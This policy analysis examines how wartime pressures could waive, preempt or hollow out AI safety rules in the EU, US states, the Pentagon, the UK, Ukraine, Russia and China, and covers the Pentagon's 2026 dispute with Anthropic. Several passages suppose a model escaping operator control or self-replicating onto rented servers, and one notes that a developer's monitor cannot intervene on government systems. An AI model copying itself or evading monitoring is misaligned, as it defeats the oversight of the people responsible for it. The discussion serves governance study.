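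There is currently little to waive under Article 46 because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and companies faced a heavier burden than legislators had expected. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025, and the EU amended the Act by ordinary procedure in less than eight months, without the pressure of a war.

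A member state that found these provisions too narrow could turn to the EU treaties. Article 346, in the consolidated text from the European Union (2016), lets a state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. It also lets a state take measures it considers necessary in connection with the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material, provided they do not harm competition in products that are not specifically military. A measure covering missile guidance software would meet that condition more easily than one covering a general-purpose model. In 2008 the Court of Justice rejected Italy's attempt to use the provision to buy Agusta helicopters without open tenders, partly because their military use was uncertain.

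*Article 347* deals with war itself. Member states must consult each other about measures that one of them may have to take in a war, or in "serious international tension constituting a threat of war," so that the internal market keeps working. The article is written on the assumption that states will depart from the ordinary rules, and it sets no deadline for their return. Greece relied on it in 1994 to justify a trade embargo against what is now North Macedonia. The Court of Justice refused to suspend the embargo while it considered the case, and Greece lifted it in 1995 before any final judgment. A state that suspended parts of the AI Act during a war could expect at least as much leeway.

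### State laws that give way to federal contracts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a federal body and a frontier developer. The exemption requires no emergency and no official's signature, and neither party has to tell the state.

This clause changes the outcome in the earlier example of a developer whose model is ten weeks short of its promised protections. If the developer signs a contract to deliver in three weeks, it cannot honor both the contract and its framework. The state-law duty to follow the framework, which carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, then does not apply to the extent that it conflicts with the contract. The company and the Pentagon could arrange this by contract alone, without a rated order or the liability shield in the Defense Production Act. A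 rated order would probably have the same effect once the company accepted it, because acceptance normally creates a contract.

The word "strictly" should preserve some duties. A contract for a model without use restrictions does not stop the developer from securing the weights or summarizing its risk assessments. A court would have to decide harder cases, such as a delivery date that a company could meet only by cutting its testing short.

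SB 53 also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, which otherwise covers certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer therefore need not treat a lawful US cyberattack on China as a catastrophe to prevent. The text does not settle whether the exclusion covers the kind of accident that would matter most, in which a model escapes its operators' control on a military network. The developer could argue that the risk came from a federal operation, and the attorney general could answer that an escape is not lawful activity.

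The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text, contains the same exclusion for lawful federal activity, but its operative sections have no clause about federal contracts. A developer relying on such a contract would have to show that federal law itself displaced the state's rule. The bill also defines a developer as a nongovernmental person or organization, so it would not cover a federal agency that retrained a model on its own. The framework and audit duties start only in January 2028.

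New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially harmonized." That description applies to their main duties. California's law and the Illinois bill treat federal contracts differently, and the description does not settle how New York's law would treat them.

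### Federal preemption in late 2026

Federal law overrides all three state laws where they conflict, whether or not they contain a clause saying so. As of late 2026, however, Congress had not passed a law that generally preempts state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, and congressional leaders left preemption out of the defense bill that December.

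President Trump then signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with valid federal law. Wilson Sonsini (2026) found that the Illinois law went further than the administration seemed to want, but considered it "far from clear" that a federal challenge would follow.

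The administration's voluntary scheme of June 2026 is a poor basis for preempting state law, because a company can usually follow both the scheme and a binding state law. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the order behind the scheme left the director of the National Security Agency to decide how much computing power brings a model under it. Illinois lets a developer comply through federal rules, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the state must first designate those rules as substantially equivalent to its own or stricter, including on independent audits.

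War would make it easier to pass a broad preemption of state AI laws. Members of Congress who opposed preemption in 2025 might have to vote on it as part of an emergency defense bill, while officials argued that fifty sets of rules were slowing the country down. The bill could also replace the state laws with a federal safety standard. If it didn't, developers would return to the voluntary commitments they had before those laws.

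### Waivers inside the US government

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, was revised in January 2023. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Senior officials must also review and approve certain new weapons before development and again before the military fields them. Some categories are exempt from this review, including weapons that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles while a human supervises.

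The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Lawyers must still examine the weapon, and the directive's testing standards still apply, but senior officials no longer check whether the program has met them. In a war with China, almost any promising weapon could qualify as an urgent military need.

The defense secretary can also rewrite the directive. Congress requires notice of changes within 30 days but has no vote on them. Pete Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy went beyond autonomous weapons and set up a board that can waive internal requirements not imposed by statute. For such rules, the official who wants the weapon and the official who can lift the rule may answer to the same person.

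Civilian agencies have their own waiver. An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the White House, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, such as testing before use and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular application after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The officer must track waivers and report them to the budget office. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems, so the waiver matters mainly for work such as border screening, disaster relief and veterans' health care, some of which would also count as critical in a war.

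### Britain's power to suspend almost any statute

Britain has no frontier-AI statute, so a wartime government would have little AI-specific law to suspend. The closest equivalent is data protection law, and the Data Protection Act 2018 already exempts data processing from many of its rules where national security or defence requires it. A minister's certificate counts as conclusive evidence that national security requires the exemption.

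If Parliament did pass an AI law, ministers could suspend it under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. The Act's definition of an emergency includes war that threatens serious damage to the country's security. In such an emergency, ministers can make regulations, normally through the monarch in council, that have the force of an Act of Parliament. The regulations can disapply other statutes and allow the government to take property, with or without compensation. A government could use them to lift a testing requirement or take over a data center.

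The Act's limits are unusually firm. To make emergency regulations, ministers must believe that the need for them is urgent and that existing law might be too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. The regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act, impose military service or ban strikes. For a long war, a government would probably prefer a new statute. In August 1939 Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act in a single day.

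| Rule | Exemption or waiver | Who decides | Time limit | Reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | Exempts systems in exclusively military, defence or national security use | Nobody; it applies automatically | None | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 46 | Postpones the conformity assessment of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority; the Commission if there is an objection | Until the company completes the assessment | To the Commission and other member states |
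| EU treaty, Article 346 | Permits states to withhold security information and take measures on arms | Member state, subject to the Court of Justice | None | None in the article |
| EU treaty, Article 347 | Presupposes national measures in war or threat of war | Member state, subject to the Court of Justice | None | Consultation with other member states |
| California SB 53 | Yields to a strictly conflicting federal contract | The developer and the federal agency; a court in a dispute | As long as the conflict lasts | None |
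| California, New York and Illinois laws | Yield to conflicting federal law | Congress, then the courts | Set by the federal law, if at all | None |
| Directive 3000.09 | Waives senior review of autonomous weapons, but not legal review | Deputy Secretary of Defense | None in the directive | Annual report to Congress on lethal autonomous weapons |
| Budget office memorandum of 2025 | Waives minimum practices for high-impact AI | Agency's chief AI officer | No fixed limit | To the budget office |
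| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Can disapply most statutes | Ministers, then Parliament | 30 days, renewable | Regulations go before Parliament, which must approve them within seven days |

### How often governments use such provisions

Nobody has to record when governments rely on an exemption such as Article 2(3), so there is no way to count how often they do. The history of Article 346 suggests they would rely on it constantly. Member states used Article 346 to keep so many defence purchases out of EU tender rules that in 2006 the European Commission issued guidance reminding them that the article was an exception.

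Governments use waivers less, at least when a named official has to justify one in public. No British government invoked Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act in the Act's first twenty years. Even in the pandemic, ministers asked Parliament for a new law instead.

But an exemption that has gone unused for decades can still be invoked. Since 1978 the US Endangered Species Act has contained a national-security exemption with hardly any conditions. A committee of senior officials, nicknamed the "God Squad," can exempt a federal project from the law's ban on endangering a species, and it must do so if the defense secretary finds this necessary for national security. No defense secretary made that finding for nearly half a century, even during the Gulf War and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Defense Secretary Hegseth made it for oil and gas operations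 in the Gulf of Mexico, and the committee granted the exemption.

The beneficiaries in this case were commercial oil companies, not the armed forces. The defense secretary only had to connect the industry's output to national security during an energy crisis. If an AI law gave a future secretary such a power, he could make the same connection much more easily for data centers or AI training. None of the AI laws discussed here grants that power in one sentence, but California's contract clause comes close for a single developer.

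Time limits seem to help bring exemptions to an end. The Marine Mammal Protection Act lets the defense secretary exempt military activities for up to two years at a time. The Pentagon used this power in 2006 and 2007 to let the Navy keep training with sonar, which can harm whales. The second exemption carried conditions to protect the animals. The Navy used the two years to prepare applications for ordinary permits, and moved to those permits when the exemption expired in 2009. The statute behind the Gulf exemption sets no comparable expiry date, so opponents have to defeat the exemption in court or wait for an official to withdraw it.

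Legislatures can also refuse to write a waiver. In May 2023, when Ukraine was short of shells, the European Commission proposed a regulation to speed up ammunition production, which included compulsory priority orders and exemptions from some working-time and environmental rules. Several members of the European Parliament objected to the exemptions, and the regulation that the EU adopted that July left out the priority orders. The EU was supplying a country at war but was not fighting, so this resistance is weak evidence of how Parliament would vote if member states were under attack. It also did not last, since a wider defence-industry program that the EU adopted in 2025 brought back priority orders for a supply crisis.

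### Secrecy and the people who enforce the rules

A rule can also stay fully in force when its enforcers can no longer see the conduct it governs. Classification, the government's system for restricting access to secret information, could create this problem for all the main duties in the state AI laws.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments, but they may redact whatever is necessary to protect national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy permits, and keep the full text for five years. California's attorney general could sue over an excessive redaction and ask for the full text, but in a war the federal government could claim that the evidence was a state secret, and judges rarely reject such claims.

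Incident reporting would be weakened more. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes injury, and Illinois gives them 72 hours. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York also allows 72 hours. But a company generally cannot give classified information to a state official who lacks a security clearance. If the incident happens on a network that the Pentagon runs, the company may never learn of it. In California, a secrecy term in the federal contract could remove the duty to report.

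The public would notice little change, because it sees little of this material in peacetime. California and Illinois keep individual incident reports out of public records and publish only anonymized totals, leaving out anything that would compromise national security. State officials would lose more, because they could no longer tell whether a year with few reports had few accidents or had accidents that were classified.

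Illinois tries to solve part of this problem with independent auditors, who must have access to unredacted safety documents. The developer can make them read the documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. But if the material is classified, an auditor also needs a clearance, and the federal government decides who gets one. The state then receives a redacted audit report. Under the engrossed bill, even the attorney general, who must enforce the law, gets the redacted version and could be unable to see the passage that shows a violation.

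Outside testing can continue under secrecy. In 2024 the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, tested an Anthropic model in a classified setting to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. The agency's specialists could ask questions that no ordinary evaluator could lawfully discuss. A wartime government could set up similar teams for cyberattack and loss of control, and they might well find more than a public auditor would. But their findings would go to the government, which would also be the customer waiting for the model. The state laws' whistleblower protections face a related difficulty, because an employee could lawfully take classified evidence only to a cleared federal authority, which might belong to the department that ordered the work.

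Governments can weaken enforcement more simply by cutting staff. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's office of operational testing, which checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions, cut to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The law still requires operational tests before a major weapon goes into full production, but fewer independent people can design the tests and question the results. AI makes this work harder because a system can behave differently after each update and may need retesting.

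The Pentagon also moved in 2025 to close the offices it had set up to reduce civilian harm. Congress had written one of them, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, into law in 2022, but the Pentagon could cut its staff without a repeal. Commanders still had the same duty under the laws of war to avoid civilian casualties, but they had fewer specialists to help them plan strikes and investigate mistakes.

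Hegseth began both sets of cuts before the war with Iran and defended them as a way to save money and reduce bureaucracy. They are therefore good evidence that a leader can undermine a rule without changing its text, but weaker evidence that war makes this more likely. War could make such cuts more or less likely. Commanders may want testers back after a weapon fails in combat. The US Navy learned the value of testing in the Second World War, when it took almost two years to fix torpedoes that it had barely tested before the fighting began.

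## AI rules in states at war or preparing for it: Ukraine, Russia and China

Ukraine and Russia have been fighting a full-scale war since February 2022, long enough for both governments to drop, rewrite or add AI rules. Neither country has a leading AI developer. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026), in *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, write that Ukraine cannot build frontier models. The best-known Russian models, from Sber and Yandex, trail the leading American and Chinese ones. So neither government has had to decide whether to hold back a model that its own developer considered dangerous. But their record shows how governments under severe military pressure treat ordinary AI law, data protection and weapons testing. China has leading developers and a detailed mobilization law, but it has not fought a major war since 1979.

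### Ukraine postponed civilian rules and left defense out

Ukraine had no AI law to suspend when Russia invaded, and its government started planning one during the war. In October 2023 it published a roadmap to prepare companies for a law modeled on the EU AI Act. The roadmap, announced in the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Artificial intelligence regulation in Ukraine* (2023), called for voluntary tools first and binding rules later.

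Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation published its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Ukraine* in 2024. In the foreword, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the digital minister and later the defense minister, promised businesses two to three years without mandatory rules. He also wrote that defense would stay unregulated because Ukraine needed more innovations "that help to fight the enemy." The ministry argued that if Ukraine restricted its own military AI, it would fall behind Russia, which would accept no such restriction. Instead, the ministry wanted an international convention with a way to check that states complied.

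Its forecast about Russia has held up so far, since Russia has opposed a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. But the argument is weaker for rules such as testing a targeting system before use, which can help Ukraine's own soldiers whatever Russia does. *Ukraine's submission in connection with resolution 79/239*, which the government sent to the United Nations, warns that hasty use of immature AI in weapons could increase civilian casualties, and that people could lose control over critical military processes if they rely on AI too much. Even so, a draft plan by the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine allows until December 2027 to set up a working group and develop recommendations on responsible military AI.

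War was only one reason for the delay in civilian regulation. The ministry also wanted to keep Ukrainian companies competitive and give a future regulator time to prepare. Fedorov added in NV's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025) that Ukraine had no developed AI market that needed strict regulation. The EU, which is at peace, has also postponed its high-risk rules. Ukraine's delay is therefore weak evidence that war displaces civilian AI law. The exclusion of defense is better evidence of how officials think in wartime, because they justified it by the war. But it also matches the EU's peacetime exemption, as Kozhukhar and Petrenko (2026) note in *Regulation of artificial intelligence*.

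Much of Ukraine's civilian program went ahead. A voluntary code of conduct appeared in December 2024, and the ministry opened a regulatory sandbox, in which companies test products under official supervision. The sandbox drew 90 applications in a year, and 15 products passed an audit, according to dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*. Ukraine signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI in 2025, the Odessa Journal reported, but the treaty does not cover national defense.

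The strongest push for a binding law in Ukraine came from the European Commission. In March 2026 it made AI rules in line with European standards a condition of EU membership, according to Sud.ua's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026). A working group of more than 100 people first met that June and had worked through 15 articles by September. The articles, summarized in 24 Канал's *Украина готовит закон об ИИ*, would ban manipulative AI, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and crime prediction based only on profiling.

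The draft would also ban live biometric identification in public places, except for security and law enforcement. The EU AI Act lets police use such systems only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. If the Ukrainian exception stays as broad as the summary suggests, it would cover most uses of face recognition that a wartime government would want.

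Ukraine's data protection law stayed in force, and the white paper reminded companies that it applied to AI. But the February 2022 martial law decree allowed the state to restrict the constitutional right to privacy. By March the Defense Ministry was using face recognition from Clearview AI, an American company, and officials later confirmed that they used it to identify dead Russian soldiers. Also in March, Italy's data protection authority announced a €20 million fine against Clearview for unlawfully collecting images of people's faces.

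Ukraine also stopped enforcing many business rules. On 13 March 2022 the government halted inspections and market surveillance while martial law lasted, though it later allowed exceptions, such as for threats to life or health. Market surveillance authorities enforce much of the EU AI Act. If Ukraine had adopted its own version of the Act by then, the law could have stayed in force with hardly anyone checking whether companies obeyed it.

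### Faster approval for drones and military software

Ukraine loosened its rules most for weapons. Drones previously needed a long review of technical paperwork, tests, and studies of whether the armed forces needed them. Officials quoted in Ukrinform's *Gov't endorses motion to speed up delivery of drones, e-warfare capabilities* called this "unacceptable" in wartime, and the government let the General Staff approve drones using the General Staff's own technical requirements. The government also stopped requiring importers of drone parts to get a Security Service permit, which had taken up to 15 days, according to Ukrinform's *Gov’t eases rules for importing UAV components*.

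In March 2023 Ukraine's government began a simplified purchasing pilot for drones and electronic-warfare equipment, which it had to renew every year. Ukrinform's *Ukraine regulates drone and electronic warfare equipment purchases during martial law* reported that the government later replaced the pilot with authority that lasts until martial law ends. The Ministry of Defence's *Government decision enhances the efficiency of drone procurement* called this a permanent procedure and said that annual renewal had made it hard for manufacturers to plan.

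Software developers also benefited. The government recognized military software, including command systems and situational-awareness programs, as an integral part of weapons and equipment, dev.ua reported. In March 2026 it eased codification, the registration a new product needs before the armed forces can readily contract for it. Sayenko Kharenko's *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products* explains that the state no longer has to confirm an urgent need for the product first. Dropping that check reduces safety little, because it tested whether the product was needed, not whether it worked. Cutting tests of the product itself is riskier, particularly for software that helps choose targets.

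By the fifth year of the war, Ukraine was writing new rules for military technology as well as removing old ones. *The Ministry of Defense has developed a mechanism for the procurement* (2026), from Ukraine's anti-corruption agency (NACP), describes the earlier supply of some new products to combat units as "unsystematic and uncontrolled." In April 2026 the government responded with a pilot that lets the Defense Ministry buy innovative products quickly and test them in combat. Two months later a parliamentary committee backed a bill on defense innovation, as Черненко (2026) reported in *Комітет ВР підтримав законопроєкт про оборонні інновації*.

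Ukraine kept tighter control over battlefield data. In March 2026 Fedorov announced that allies could use the data to train AI for drones, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026). The collection includes millions of labeled frames from tens of thousands of combat flights, and DW reports more than two million hours of footage, with over five terabytes added daily. Developers train on the defence ministry's platform without direct access to sensitive databases, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield*.

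Ukraine's partners also cannot take the videos away. Steckler and Winter-Levy see this as leverage, because allies who want fresh data must keep working with Kyiv. The restriction fits Ukraine's war aims because it protects secrets and keeps allies engaged. Safeguards against the theft of model weights might survive a great-power war for the same reason. But controlling the data does not by itself limit how the partners' weapons behave once trained on it.

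### Russia compelled suppliers and inspected companies less

Russia did not declare war on Ukraine, so its government wanted economic powers that did not require a declaration. A law that President Vladimir Putin signed on 14 July 2022 lets the government introduce "special economic measures" for military operations abroad. Under these measures, companies may not refuse defense contracts needed for the operation. The government can also draw on state reserves, start up idle mobilization capacity and set special rules on overtime, night work and holidays. That September, Russia made it a crime for a manager to refuse a defense contract after being penalized for an earlier refusal.

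The duty resembles that of a company that receives a rated order under the US Defense Production Act. There is no well-documented case of the Russian government using the law against an AI developer. It may not need to, because the state owns a majority of Sber, which makes the GigaChat models, and can appoint managers who will cooperate.

Russia's rules for civilian AI were loose well before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Under a 2020 law on experimental legal regimes, the government can temporarily exempt approved companies from certain ordinary rules while they test driverless vehicles, drones or medical AI. The city of Moscow began a separate five-year AI experiment in July 2020, which gave participants access to anonymized personal data. Both measures were meant to encourage innovation. Russia's AI code of ethics, which companies began signing in 2021, is voluntary and covers only civilian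 uses.

Russia's government does not appear to have suspended any civilian AI rule because of the war, and it tightened some. A 2024 law requires participants in the experimental regimes to carry liability insurance for harm and provides for commissions to investigate harm caused by AI. On the day Putin signed the law on defense contracts, he also signed one requiring companies to report leaks of personal data to the regulator within 24 hours. The war may have strengthened the case for this rule, because leaks had become a security problem as well as a privacy problem.

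Enforcement weakened, however. On 10 March 2022, three days before Ukraine halted its inspections, Russia stopped most routine inspections of businesses. Two weeks later it exempted accredited IT companies from routine inspections until the end of 2024. The Russian government presented these measures as economic support under sanctions. Both countries kept civilian rules in force but checked compliance much less, and neither government had to decide that AI was important to the war.

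The Council of Europe also expelled Russia over the invasion in March 2022, and the European Court of Human Rights has no jurisdiction over anything Russia has done since 16 September 2022. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the court held that Moscow police had violated a man's rights by using face recognition to find and arrest him after a peaceful protest in 2019, but it could not rule on a similar arrest made today.

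### China's power to mobilize companies

China's National Defense Mobilization Law took effect in July 2010. It applies when the state's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is under threat, which in Beijing's view would include a conflict over Taiwan. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the congress's annual sessions, decides on a general or partial mobilization, and the president issues the order. If the threat is direct and requires an immediate response, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission (which commands the armed forces) can take the necessary measures at once and report to the Standing Committee.

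After a mobilization decision, the state can requisition civilian resources if its own reserves cannot meet the need in time. The law defines these resources as facilities, equipment, sites and other materials used for production, services or daily life. The armed forces submit their needs, and local governments carry out the requisition and issue receipts. Every organization must comply, and the government can compel and fine a company that refuses. The state should return the property after use and compensate the owner for direct economic losses.

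A data center clearly fits this definition. It is less clear whether model weights count as "other materials," but the law gives the government other options. The government can take control of telecommunications, information networks and energy supply, and can have designated companies switch to military production or expand it. It can also call up men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 for defense service, and might use this power to keep some technical staff at work.

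A developer that thought its model too dangerous to hand over would have little basis for refusing. The law exempts household necessities, homes, the essential supplies of institutions such as orphanages and care homes, and anything that other laws or regulations protect from requisition. The State Council could therefore write a rule that kept unready models out of military use. Without such a rule, the developer probably could not sue, because China's Administrative Litigation Law bars lawsuits over acts of state such as national defense.

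China has never used these powers in a major war, so it is uncertain how officials would apply them to an AI company. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to steer private labs before it seizes any. It notes that China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan already provides for state purchases of computing services, evaluation of models, and national monitoring and dispatch. A developer that relied on the state for computing power would find it hard to refuse a military request, even without a mobilization order. According to the Review, Beijing would consider harsher measures if a lab became indispensable and still resisted guidance, or if labs moved their computing abroad.

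### Chinese AI rules and voluntary promises

China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, cover services offered to the public. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that providers able to influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. They must show, among other things, that a model upholds "core socialist values," avoids discrimination and is reliable. The Measures do not apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in China, so a model built for the army, or one still in training, needs no wartime exemption from them.

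A 2025 technical standard lists 31 categories of risk, but Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese regulation still deals mostly with content and security and less with catastrophes. A government at war would have strong reason to keep the content rules, and probably to tighten them, because they help it control information. It would have less reason to keep rules against misuse or loss of control.

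For catastrophic risks, China relies mainly on guidance and voluntary promises. Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024, promising to assess models before release and test them throughout their use. An update in July 2025 added the risk of abuse in high-risk fields, and five more companies joined. The same month, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework for developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can lead a developer to restrict further development or release.

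Few companies have publicly followed through on their safety commitments. Three Chinese developers promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish safety frameworks, but according to Zhang and colleagues, neither they nor several other signatories have done so. Zhang and colleagues also cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities but has not released the findings. A company that has never said at what point it would pause has no specific commitment on pausing that a wartime government could override.

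### Emergency law as a brake in wartime

Chinese leaders have begun to treat dangerous AI as a possible national emergency. In February 2025 a national emergency plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and in April President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. China's Emergency Response Law sets out four phases: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for warning signs, containing the damage and rescuing people, and rebuilding. Nonbinding guidance issued in September 2025 applies these phases to generative AI and sets four levels of severity.

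Suppose a Chinese developer discovers during a war over Taiwan that one of its models has copied itself onto rented servers. The company should already have monitoring to catch this, and it would report the incident and cut off access to the model. Officials could have cloud companies suspend the servers. They could also shut down a data center under the Emergency Response Law, which lets authorities close sites and stop activities that could make an accident worse. Afterward, engineers would investigate and change the safeguards. The state would not need the developer's consent or a judge's approval for any of this.

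Most of these powers help only after something has gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to act earlier by requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain safety frameworks, as part of the first two phases. If China adopted this before a war, officials would already know which safeguards each ability required when the army asked for a new model, and would not have to decide while the army waited.

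The army is also the main obstacle to using emergency law this way. Civilian emergency officials have no authority over systems that the Central Military Commission controls. A serious dispute would go up to Xi, who leads the Communist Party and chairs the commission. He could order everyone to stop using a model, and no company or agency could resist, but he could also decide that the war required keeping the model in use.

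Experience suggests that Chinese officials can act quickly once they accept that a danger exists. In early 2026 an AI agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Central regulators soon restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies over data security, and an official cybersecurity body warned that it could delete important data by misinterpreting its instructions. But the state could easily do without OpenClaw, and would find it harder to give up a model that was guiding cyberattacks in a war.

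The Covid-19 outbreak is a harder case. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness. Less than three weeks later, the government locked down the city of about 11 million people. An engineer who reported a loss of control during a war would also be telling superiors that they had to switch off a weapon they were counting on. If the model were spreading between data centers, they might have less than three weeks to accept the warning.

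## Pressure through government purchasing: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Chinese officials can direct a developer under laws that leave it little room to refuse, whereas the US military usually buys its AI, and a supplier that dislikes the terms can decline to sell. When Anthropic declined to drop two use restrictions in 2026, the Pentagon showed how much pressure a government can apply as a customer. The fullest public record of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

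### A contract with two restrictions

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, and in July its AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received agreements with the same ceiling. Anthropic also obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

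Anthropic's usage policy for the military was already looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon knew about both restrictions when it cleared the company, and it identified no supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2026.

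Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the policy. It could not see what military users asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not intervene. The two restrictions therefore depended on the Pentagon honoring them. The same arrangement would defeat any safeguard against loss of control that relied on the developer monitoring the model.

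### The demand for "any lawful use"

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude by the department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. It gave up more of its policy in this ordinary bargaining than under any later threat.

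Hegseth turned the demand into general policy on 9 January 2026. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He also wrote that the department had to accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning models that do not reliably act as people intend. Officials thus decided to trade some safety for speed in peacetime, seven weeks before the war with Iran began.

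Under an "any lawful use" clause, the supplier cannot set its own limits on what the military does with a model, so protection depends on the law. The main rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that the defense secretary can rewrite. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, US agencies can buy commercial records of people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and a model could assemble them into profiles of millions of people.

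From December to March, Amodei exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to a restriction. Anthropic was apparently offering some flexibility, but an officer facing incoming missiles could hardly wait for a company to answer a call. Michael later described the offer as a demand for an approval role in military operations.

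### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government and its contractors. He might instead use the DPA to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

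The two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to keep and the other that it was too important to do without. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, except that agencies such as the Pentagon would have a six-month phase-out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government did not pursue the DPA threat.

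Michael wrote the justification afterward, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract, but they never signed one.

Civilian agencies had already begun to comply. The Treasury and the State Department dropped Claude, and the National Nuclear Security Administration paused agency-funded work that used it and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. If the orders covered the agency's classified tests of Anthropic's models, the government gave up a check on nuclear misuse because of a dispute about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

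### What rival developers agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work a few days earlier. OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" and no high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

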